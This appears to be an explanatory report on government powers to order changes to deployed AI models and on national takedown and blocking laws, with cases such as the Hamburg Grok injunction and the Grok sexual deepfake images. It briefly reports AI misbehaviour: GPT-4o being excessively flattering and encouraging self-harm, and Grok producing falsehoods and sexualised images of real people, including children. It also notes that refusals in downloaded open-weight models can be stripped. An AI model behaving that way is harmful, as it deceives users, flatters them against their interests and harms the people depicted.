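# Government Powers to Order Changes to Deployed AI Models, and How They Can Be Abused

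## What does it mean to order a change to a deployed AI model?

Governments can make a website remove a page, make internet providers block an entire service, and require some online businesses to register before they open. In the 2020s they began to use similar powers on AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which write text, draw pictures or produce computer code on request. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 and let it return once its maker, OpenAI, had added disclosures (Sun, Parker and colleagues, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). The same year, China issued rules requiring chatbot operators to correct models that produce illegal content. Since then, governments have used powers from several unrelated bodies of law, including platform regulation, product safety, export control and military procurement.

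A deployed model is one that people outside the company that developed it can already use. An order to change one can range from requiring that a chatbot stop repeating a sentence to requiring that the company switch the model off everywhere. The changes an authority can usefully demand depend on how the service is built and who holds the model.

### The parts of a deployed service

A question typed into ChatGPT passes through several pieces of software, only one of which is the model in the strict sense. Sun and colleagues define the model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The parameters, which engineers call weights, are the numbers produced by the developer's training run, and whoever holds them can run the model. The system is the model plus everything around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the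 example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

An authority may want changes to a model's weights or to any of the parts around them. One such part is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation. Another is the safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block content they flag as harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes some that check the request before it reaches the model and others that check the answer before it reaches the user. An authority may also want changes to product features, such as web search, image generation or a chatbot's ability to post in public, or to the rules on who may have an account.

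Some of these are much easier for a company to change than others. To change the weights, the developer has to train the model further. System prompts, filter rules and settings are configuration, which the provider can edit directly. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for safeguards around small language models, keeps its moderation rules in configuration so that the operator can revise them without retraining.

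The boundary between model and system also matters in law, because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to model providers and system providers. Some parts are hard to classify. By Sun and colleagues' test, a system prompt is outside the model because it contains no trained parameters. A classifier that learned from data may count as part of a model, but a simple list of banned words does not. An order to change "the model" could therefore miss the part that needs changing. On Sun and colleagues' reading, something similar may have happened in Italy, where the remedy changed the service but the weights may already have absorbed the personal data that prompted the ban.

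### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch for misuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these measures work on a copy that someone has downloaded. People can download a model when its developer publishes the weights, which makes it an open-weight model.

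*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update, outside testers found the hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Anyone running a copy can also disable the filters that came with it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial, and can train away the model's refusals.

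An order to the developer of an open-weight model can change only what the developer still controls: future releases, its own hosted version, and the official download page. To change other copies, an authority would have to target the businesses that run them for customers or the hubs that distribute them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found none that covers those hubs. Developers can embed fingerprints that help investigators trace a modified copy to its source, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these fingerprints are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

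A government that can give orders to the provider of a hosted model gains the provider's central control over that model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), discussing countries that depend on American models, observes that an administrative order can cut off access to a hosted model at any time and without notice. France's president has warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

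### Seven kinds of order

Suppose a chatbot keeps telling users that a named deputy mayor took a bribe when she did not. The nearest real case is from Germany, where in September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely described the campaigning association Campact as taxpayer-funded. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises the decision. In the deputy mayor's case, an authority could choose from seven kinds of order.

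1. Block certain outputs. The provider must see to it that the chatbot stops making the claim about the bribe. The Hamburg injunction is of this kind. Such an order can also cover a whole category of output, which was the issue when Offlimits (2026), a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, took xAI to court over what Grok may generate.
2. Change a feature or a default. The authority leaves the weights alone and alters the product. The chatbot must search the web before it answers questions about living people, say, or must stop posting replies in public, where the story about the deputy mayor spreads.
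3. Add a safeguard. The provider has to install something general, such as a classifier that holds back accusations of crime against named people unless a source supports them. The European Commission's *Article 93* page, which carries the text of that article of the AI Act, includes a power to request mitigation measures from the provider of a general-purpose model, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk at the level of the whole Union. One deputy mayor would not meet that test.
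4. Remove a safeguard. The provider has already fitted a filter that catches the bribery story, and a government hostile to the deputy mayor tells it to take the filter out. Armed forces have a different motive for wanting this power. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats the refusals and content limits that a supplier builds into a model as a form of outside control over military decisions.
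5. Retrain or delete. The provider must train the model further until it no longer produces the story, or else erase it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Perez reprints, oblige a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and then to make corrections by measures "such as model optimization training". Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to take out of a model once training has put it there.
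6. Limit who may use the model. At its narrowest this shuts out one person, perhaps the user who keeps prompting the chatbot to write up the bribe and then circulates the result. A San Francisco judge kept one man's account blocked in April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. At its widest it can shut out every foreign national, which is what the US government demanded for two models of the company Anthropic in June 2026.
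7. Withdraw the model. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which holds the AI Act's definitions, withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it for them. Both definitions speak of systems, although Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for the recall of a model. To pull a chatbot over one falsehood about one official would be out of all proportion. For a hosted model it is also the only one of the seven that is sure to end the falsehood.

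An authority can move from one kind of order to another. Under the Chinese rules, regulators may order a provider to correct its service, and may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Powers to halt a system are still rare, however. Perez found binding ones in seven of the forty instruments, and found no AI-specific American law that lets an authority halt a system already in operation.

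### Removing an item and governing future answers

A takedown order requires a platform to remove existing content. According to *Decisions to act against illegal content*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, an authority issuing an order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, must name its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal and give the platform enough information to identify and locate it. The law gives "one or more exact URL" as an example of such information, in the text on Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)* page. The platform deletes the content at that address, and anyone with the address can check that it is gone.

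The chatbot composes the story about the deputy mayor afresh each time somebody asks, perhaps in other words or another language, or as an insinuation that never mentions a bribe. An order against the story therefore covers an open-ended set of answers that do not exist yet, and somebody has to decide which of them count as the same falsehood. Nobody can inspect them all, so checking compliance means asking sample questions and reasoning from the answers. A filter wide enough to catch every version will also block the user who asks whether the rumour is true, the journalist who wants a summary of the ruling that cleared her, and possibly questions about another woman with the same name. A provider that fears a fine has good reason to over-comply, meaning to refuse more than the law requires, and the simplest way is to refuse all questions about her. The same blanket refusal would also shield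 an official who had taken a bribe.

Platforms face a weaker form of the same difficulty when an order covers reposts of an item, because someone still has to post each copy and the platform has an original to compare it with.

The Hamburg injunction is a borderline case of an order to change a deployed model. It concerned a post that Grok's account had published on X, which is why, according to Hogan Lovells, the court could apply the ordinary German law on false statements. But it also covers future output, since heise's *LG Hamburg* report says xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim. When the reporters asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, it correctly said no, though they tested only one phrasing on one morning.

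### Orders, conditions, contracts and pressure

A company may make any of the seven changes without a formal order, and some official "requests" are in effect orders. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Korean agency may likewise "request" an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and Perez points out that the company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

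A licence condition takes effect earlier and less visibly. Chinese authorities assess chatbot services against a technical document when the services file for approval, so a company that wants to operate makes the required changes in advance.

Governments are also customers, and can ask for a change as a term of the contract. If a government threatens to punish a vendor for refusing, the request is hard to tell from an order. In February 2026 the US government gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of its models or face consequences that included designation as a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this episode, as well as draft procurement rules that would require every AI vendor to grant irrevocable rights of use.

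Informal pressure is a request or threat with no legal instrument behind it. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 at the government's request, but under protest. According to Perez, the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. A company that yields to such pressure has no government decision to challenge in court, and the public may never learn about it.

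The GPT-5.6 delay also came before launch, when only a small circle was using the model. An authority deciding whether to approve a launch has to judge what a model might do, and a refusal withholds something people don't yet have. After launch the authority can point to answers the model has actually given, but it is also interfering with something people rely on. US policy has so far avoided compulsory approval. A June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days and disclaims any licensing requirement. The EU has focused more on the period before launch. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) finds that the AI Act's tools for correcting bias are strongest before launch, with later correction left mostly to the providers.

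### Who decides, on what ground, and who can check?

Perez asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what it is technically possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Governments can demand a wider range of changes to a deployed model, and three questions cover most of what matters about any power to do so.

The first is who decides. The deputy mayor could go to court, as Campact did, or complain to a regulator. If her party runs the relevant ministry, she could also have a colleague there phone the company.

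The second question is what ground the order rests on. A false statement of fact is a narrow ground, and evidence can settle whether the statement is false. In the Hamburg case, xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and submitted nothing. "Public safety" is a much wider ground. Kuenzler and Schmid observe that authorities have used safety, public security and public health to justify restrictions on speech, and they worry that officials will pressure AI companies to promote particular agendas.

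The third is who can check the order and its effects. xAI could contest the Hamburg injunction, and anyone with an account could ask Grok the question. Outsiders can check much less about the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, because the US government has not published it or stated its legal basis. Sometimes outsiders can see a change but not its cause. The US government's chatbot, which opened on America.gov on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), and users could only speculate about whether the administration had intervened.

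## How do takedown and blocking laws work?

Legislators wrote today's takedown and blocking laws for platforms, where one person posts something and a company stores it. The laws differ most in who can start the process. In the United States, the person shown in an intimate picture can start it by sending a request. In Australia a regulator must start it, and in India a ministry or a senior police officer must. The British regulator enforces general duties and needs a court's approval to cut off a service. The EU has several procedures, and which one applies depends on the platform's size and the kind of breach.

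The laws also differ in how far an order reaches. An order to remove one item leaves the rest of the service available. The platform can delete the item or geoblock it, hiding it from users whose network address places them in the country concerned. A blocking order shuts out the whole service, including lawful material. It usually goes to other companies, such as internet providers and app stores, because a service that obeyed its regulator would seldom need blocking. Geoblocks and blocking orders apply only within the country, and people there can often get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. Worldwide removal prevents this, but it lets officials in one country decide what people in every other country can see.

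### The American 48-hour rule

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them on request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The removal requirement has applied since 19 May 2026. The person in the image, or an authorised representative, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The rule covers both real and AI-generated images.

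The platform alone decides whether the request is valid, with no prior review by an official, and its incentives mostly point towards removal. If the circumstances suggest unlawful publication and the platform removes the image in good faith, it is not liable, even if the image later proves lawful. If it ignores a valid request, it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the rule. The removal procedure gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice or appeal. The FTC guide for businesses advises platforms to give each requester a tracking number and to explain any refusal, but recommends nothing comparable for the poster.

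The duty applies to services that are open to the public and mainly carry what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email, broadband providers and sites that mostly show material they selected themselves. In May 2026 the FTC's chairman wrote to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. A week later the FTC (2026) sent warnings to twelve companies whose "nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to lack a process for removal requests. It did not demand that they stop offering the tools, because the removal duty concerns published images. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still directed victims to the agency's complaint site, and no lawsuit under the removal rule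 appears to have been filed by then.

### Australia's notices and the worldwide question

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a platform to remove material without a court order or a complaint from the person affected. The power comes from section 109 of the Online Safety Act 2021, which Justice Kennett examined in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024). It covers "class 1 material", which includes films so violent or offensive that the national classification board would probably refuse to classify them. If people in Australia can access such material, the Commissioner may send the platform a removal notice. The platform must then take "all reasonable steps" to remove it within 24 hours, unless the Commissioner allows longer. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the power applies wherever the provider or the content is located.

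A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to 500 penalty units, or five times that for a company. The value of a unit rises with inflation, and in 2024 the maximum for a company was A$782,500. The Commissioner can also ask the Federal Court for an injunction. A platform that disagrees with a notice can ask a tribunal to reconsider whether the material is class 1, and can challenge the notice's legality in court. A court will ordinarily treat the notice as valid until someone shows a flaw in it. Kennett thought many kinds of litigation would otherwise become unwieldy.

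The case before him began on 15 April 2024, when an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day the Commissioner's office sent X an informal request and then a removal notice listing 65 posts. Meta and Reddit deleted the posts on their platforms, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X offered only to geoblock its 65 posts in Australia. The Commissioner argued that this was inadequate because many Australians use VPNs, and asked the court to make X hide the posts worldwide. Kennett granted a temporary injunction on 22 April, at a hearing where X's lawyer had no proper instructions. On 13 May, after hearing both sides, he refused to extend it.

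Kennett's reasoning depended on two phrases in the Act. A post counts as removed when no user "in Australia" can reach it, and he took this to mean anyone physically there, with or without a VPN. He therefore agreed with the Commissioner that a geoblock does not fully remove a post. But a notice can require only "reasonable" steps. Kennett read this as the steps it is reasonable to demand of a provider, which may be fewer than those a provider could reasonably choose to take. X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, but forcing it to do so would let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. Kennett held that Parliament would have had to grant that power clearly.

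He also had practical doubts. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and anyone who wanted the video could find it on other sites. The ruling was interim and reached over a weekend, and the Commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, so there was no final judgment on the point.

Courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Google v Equustek*, ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then barred enforcement of that order in the United States. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about posts insulting an Austrian politician (*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*), that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering worldwide removal, provided the court respects international law. It also allowed orders that cover posts with equivalent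 wording, as long as the platform does not have to judge for itself what is equivalent. Whether a worldwide order works depends less on its wording than on whether the company has staff, money or customers within the court's reach.

### India's two routes

India's Information Technology Act 2000 gives the government two ways to have material taken down, and a major lawsuit has dealt with the choice between them.

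Under section 69A, only the central government can order content blocked, and only on listed grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, defence, state security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to serious offences connected with any of these. A false bribery story about a deputy mayor would not ordinarily qualify. Under rules from 2009, a committee of officials examines each request and gives the platform, or the poster if officials can identify one, at least 48 hours to respond. In an emergency the government can block first and consult the committee within 48 hours. The government must record its reasons in writing, but the rules keep requests and the resulting action confidential. People at a platform that disobeys face up to seven years in prison. The Act provides no ordinary appeal, so a company has to petition a High Court. In *Shreya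 Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld section 69A, partly because of the procedural protections.

Section 79 protects an "intermediary" from liability for what its users post. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends information on another person's behalf. Under section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses this protection if the government or one of its agencies notifies it that material is being used for an unlawful act and it fails to remove the material promptly. State governments and their police can send such notices too, and "unlawful" covers far more than the grounds in section 69A. Formally, the platform can refuse, but it may then have to defend the user's post in court as though the post were its own.

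In October 2024 the Home Ministry opened a portal called Sahyog, through which authorised agencies send section 79(3)(b) notices to platforms. X refused to join and sued in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79 only describes when a platform loses its immunity, and that officials were using it as a blocking power without the protections attached to section 69A. On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case. He held that section 79(3)(b) and its rules are a sufficient basis for the notices, and called the portal "an instrument of public good". He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. X appealed.

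The government narrowed the procedure soon afterwards. Since November 2025, only senior officials may send the notices, at the rank of joint secretary or, for the police, deputy inspector-general. They must give the legal basis and identify the material in each notice, and a more senior official reviews the notices every month.

Amendments that took effect in India on 20 February 2026 cut the time platforms have to act on a government or court takedown notice from 36 hours to three, PTC News (2026) reported. Three hours may be enough for a lawyer to read the notice, but it is hardly enough for a court to hear a challenge. Companies had ten days to prepare, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co.

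According to Bar and Bench (2026), the same amendments extend the existing takedown duties to synthetic content, meaning images, sound and video that people create or alter by computer. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* reports that platforms must also label this content and attach information about its origin. PTC News adds that they must use technical tools to block certain kinds of it, including child sexual abuse material, forged documents and deceptive depictions of people. Of these duties, blocking is the most similar to the orders in the previous section that govern future output, because platforms must catch material that no official has yet identified.

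### Britain's duties and court orders

The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives platforms and search engines in Britain general duties, including assessing the risk of illegal content, protecting children and handling complaints. Platforms must also take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can enforce these duties but does not rule on individual posts. It can also enforce duties that weigh against removing content. Services must have regard to freedom of expression and privacy, and the largest must take care with journalism and content of democratic importance.

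When Ofcom suspects a breach, it issues a provisional notice, and the company can respond. If Ofcom still believes there was a breach, it makes a confirmation decision, which can set out the steps the company must take and a deadline for each. Ofcom can also impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully and reasonably but does not decide the case afresh. Ofcom must publish details of its decisions but can leave out confidential material.

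To go further, Ofcom must apply to a court. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the court can make a service restriction order against "ancillary services", the businesses that help a platform operate, such as payment processors, advertising networks and search engines that list it. They must comply whether they are inside or outside the UK. If such an order has not prevented significant harm to people in the UK, or probably would not, section 146 lets the court make an access restriction order, which requires internet providers and app stores to block access to the platform. When the risk is too serious to wait for a full investigation, Ofcom can ask for an interim order under section 145, which has been in force since January 2024.

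A foreign platform with no British office can ignore a fine fairly easily. Losing its payment processor is harder to ignore, and a court can cause that loss without enforcing an order against the platform itself.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) relies on other laws to define illegal content. Under its opening recitals, content is illegal if any EU law, or any national law compatible with EU law, makes it so, but an eyewitness video of a possible crime is not illegal merely because it shows an illegal act. By that test, the Wakeley video would have been lawful unless a national law specifically banned it.

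The power to order removal also comes from other laws, and depending on the country, either a court or an administrative authority can hold it, as a recital on Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services* page confirms. Under the DSA, the order must include the reasons and location details described in the previous section and explain how the provider and the poster can challenge it. Its territorial reach must not exceed what its purpose strictly requires. According to the text that Prighter reproduces, the provider must report back without undue delay on whether and when it acted. It must also tell the poster. The DSA sets no deadline for the removal itself, but other laws may. For example, an EU regulation on terrorist content gives providers one hour. Penalties for ignoring the order come mostly from the law under which it was issued.

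The European Commission has further powers over platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These powers concern how the service works more than what is on it. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties until the company complies. It made its first such decision on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists the grounds, none of which concerned a particular post: a misleading blue checkmark that users could buy, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and barriers for researchers who wanted data. X had to propose corrections by set deadlines.

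The Commission can also act before an investigation ends. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users, it can order interim measures on a preliminary finding of a breach, for a limited period that it can renew. The company can also offer commitments to change its service, which the Commission can make binding. TikTok settled one part of its case this way on the day the Commission fined X. Pingen reports that TikTok promised to show each advertisement in its archive exactly as users saw it and to update the archive within 24 hours. It had up to twelve months to make these changes. The Commission makes no finding of a breach when it accepts commitments, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them.

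Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and the Commission must publish the main content of each decision. The Commission's power over product design under the DSA can also affect AI tools. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into how X added Grok to its platform.

The DSA's crisis mechanism, Article 36, covers extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). If the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recommends action, the Commission may require very large services to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to take measures against it. The company picks the specific measures. *The DSA’s crisis approach*, from the DSA Observatory, finds some of the options, such as "adapting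 content moderation processes", so vague that it is hard to predict what the Commission would ask for. It also notes that the measures may be pre-emptive. They can last three months, and the Commission can extend them for up to three more if the Board recommends it.

Cutting off access is the last resort. Each country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that must act independently and take no instructions from other authorities, according to Hannes Snellman's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*. The Coordinator must first require the company's management to adopt an action plan. It can ask a court to restrict access only if the plan fails, the breach continues and causes serious harm, and the breach amounts to a crime that threatens people's life or safety, according to Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*. Before applying, it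 must normally give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The provider and others with a legitimate interest can take part in the court proceedings. A restriction lasts four weeks, though the court can allow extensions.

Ireland's version matters more than most because many of the largest American platforms have their EU headquarters there. The *Digital Services Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission, 2024) limits each blocking period to 28 days. Before seeking an extension, the Irish media regulator must consider how many users would lose access to lawful information and whether they have an adequate alternative.

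### The five regimes side by side

India, the UK and the EU have more than one row because each has more than one procedure. "Public" refers to the order itself, since a lawsuit can reveal any of these orders.

| Power | Who decides | Ground | Time to act | Main penalty | Who can challenge, and where | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: removal request | Platform, at the request of the person shown | Intimate image published without consent | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | Platform, in court; the Act gives the poster no appeal | No |
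| Australia: removal notice | eSafety Commissioner | Class 1 material | 24 hours | 500 penalty units, five times that for companies | Platform, in a tribunal or court | Not automatically |
| India: section 69A | Central government | Security, public order and related grounds | Set in the order | Up to seven years in prison | Platform or poster, in a High Court | No, confidential |
| India: section 79(3)(b) | Senior central or state officials | Any unlawful act | 3 hours | Loss of immunity for the post | Platform, in a High Court | Not automatically |
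| UK: confirmation decision | Ofcom | Breach of a duty | Set in the decision | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Company, in the Upper Tribunal | Yes, with omissions |
| UK: restriction orders | Court, at Ofcom's request | Continuing breach; for a block, significant harm too | Set by the court | Court enforcement | Parties, in court | Through the court |
| EU: removal order | National court or authority | Content illegal under EU or national law | None in the DSA; 1 hour for terrorist content | Set mostly by the law behind the order | Provider and poster, under national law | Not automatically; poster informed |
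| EU: Commission decision | European Commission | Breach of the DSA, urgent risk or crisis | Set in the decision | 6% of worldwide turnover | Company, in the EU's courts | Yes, main content |
| EU: temporary restriction | National court, at the regulator's request | Serious harm and a crime that threatens life or safety | Set by the court; lasts 4 weeks, extendable | Set by national law | Provider and interested parties, in court | Through the court |

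## Do existing laws reach AI chatbots?

A chatbot's answers come from software supplied by the company that runs it, not from users' posts, so a regulator who wants to use platform law must first show that the law applies. This difficulty arises with the immunity that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, the definition of a regulated service, and the EU's list of very large services. Data-protection and consumer-protection law avoid most of it because they apply to companies whether or not users supply the content.

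### Who is the author of a chatbot's answer?

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information counts as a provider. On a plain reading, that includes the company behind a chatbot, since its model composes the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote section 230, read it this way. The Indian and EU immunities are similarly limited to information that comes from users.

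The opposing view is that the person who types the request is the real author. X took roughly this position in January 2026, when users were making sexualised pictures of real people with Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This view has some merit, since the user chooses the victim, supplies her photograph and describes the result. But the company's model generates the picture, and the company decides which requests the model refuses.

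Losing immunity makes a company easier to sue but does not give a regulator power over it. That power depends on whether the service fits a definition in the regulator's own statute. A chatbot that writes its own answers may not fit. Writing those answers can therefore expose the company to lawsuits while keeping it outside a platform regulator's authority.

### The gap in the British Act

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with it and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

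Even when the Act covers a chatbot, its duties on illegal content do not apply to many of the chatbot's answers. Those duties apply to material that users share with each other or encounter in or through search results, so they do not apply to an answer that one person receives in private and that the chatbot produced without searching the web. If such an answer is pornographic, a separate part of the Act requires age checks.

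CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI offered Grok as a standalone service and that X also built a version into its platform, which gave it a much wider audience. The same model could therefore produce the same illegal image in either place. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share what Grok makes. It said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, and could only consider whether xAI had failed to check users' ages. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site for failing to check ages, but the fine did nothing for the people whose pictures its customers altered.

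Parliament has since given ministers a way to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It lets a minister bring unregulated AI services under the Online Safety Act by regulation, without another full statute. Critics said the power was too broad. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the amendment, as proposed, let ministers rewrite any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated material.

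Ministers have not yet used this power. The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026, which closes on 26 January 2027, and plans to lay regulations before Parliament later in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers have already decided to close the gaps and are asking how to do it. Until the regulations take effect, a standalone chatbot that neither searches the web nor makes pornography remains outside the Act.

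### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot does not look much like that, but ChatGPT can also search the web, so it might count as a search engine.

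On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), reportedly the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. From then on it must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to minors, users' health, elections and fundamental rights. The designation has therefore not yet forced any change to the product.

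It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use the search function, a minority of ChatGPT's users there. Most conversations need no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment, but they also cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. If the designation covers only search, the Commission will have a firm basis for demanding changes to how ChatGPT finds and ranks web pages, but a weaker one for changes to what the model writes without searching. They think the risk assessment could still cover the model, because the model's design affects the quality of the information users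 get.

### The Grok images

Grok on X did not need its own designation because X was already designated. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Some showed children undressed or in sexual positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by extrapolating from a sample.

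India's government was the first of the six discussed here to act. On 2 January 2026 its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images, and warned that the company could lose its immunity under section 79. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation. In the same week the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation into the images (CADE Project, *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*).

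X made its first change on 9 January, limiting image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images in the standalone app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Malaysia followed on 11 January, after its communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI and judged that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. Indian officials said around the same time that X had admitted its failings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

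Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Late that day X announced its second change. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. X also said it would block the generation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its case open. On 16 January California sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of the images.

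Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia lifted its block conditionally on 1 February, after X described its measures in a letter. Meanwhile, the European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

| Government | First formal step | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| India | Notice to X, 2 January 2026 | X's promise to comply, about 11 January |
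| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | Access restored on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Notices to X and xAI, then a block on 11 January | Access restored, 23 January |
| California | Investigation of xAI, 14 January | Letter demanding that xAI stop, 16 January |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation of X, 12 January | Investigation narrowed, 14 October; still open |
| European Union | Order to keep documents, early January; investigation of X, 26 January | Investigation still open in early December |

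X's restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 17 February, Ofcom announced its own "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, to run through February and March using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control, according to Digital Policy Alert.

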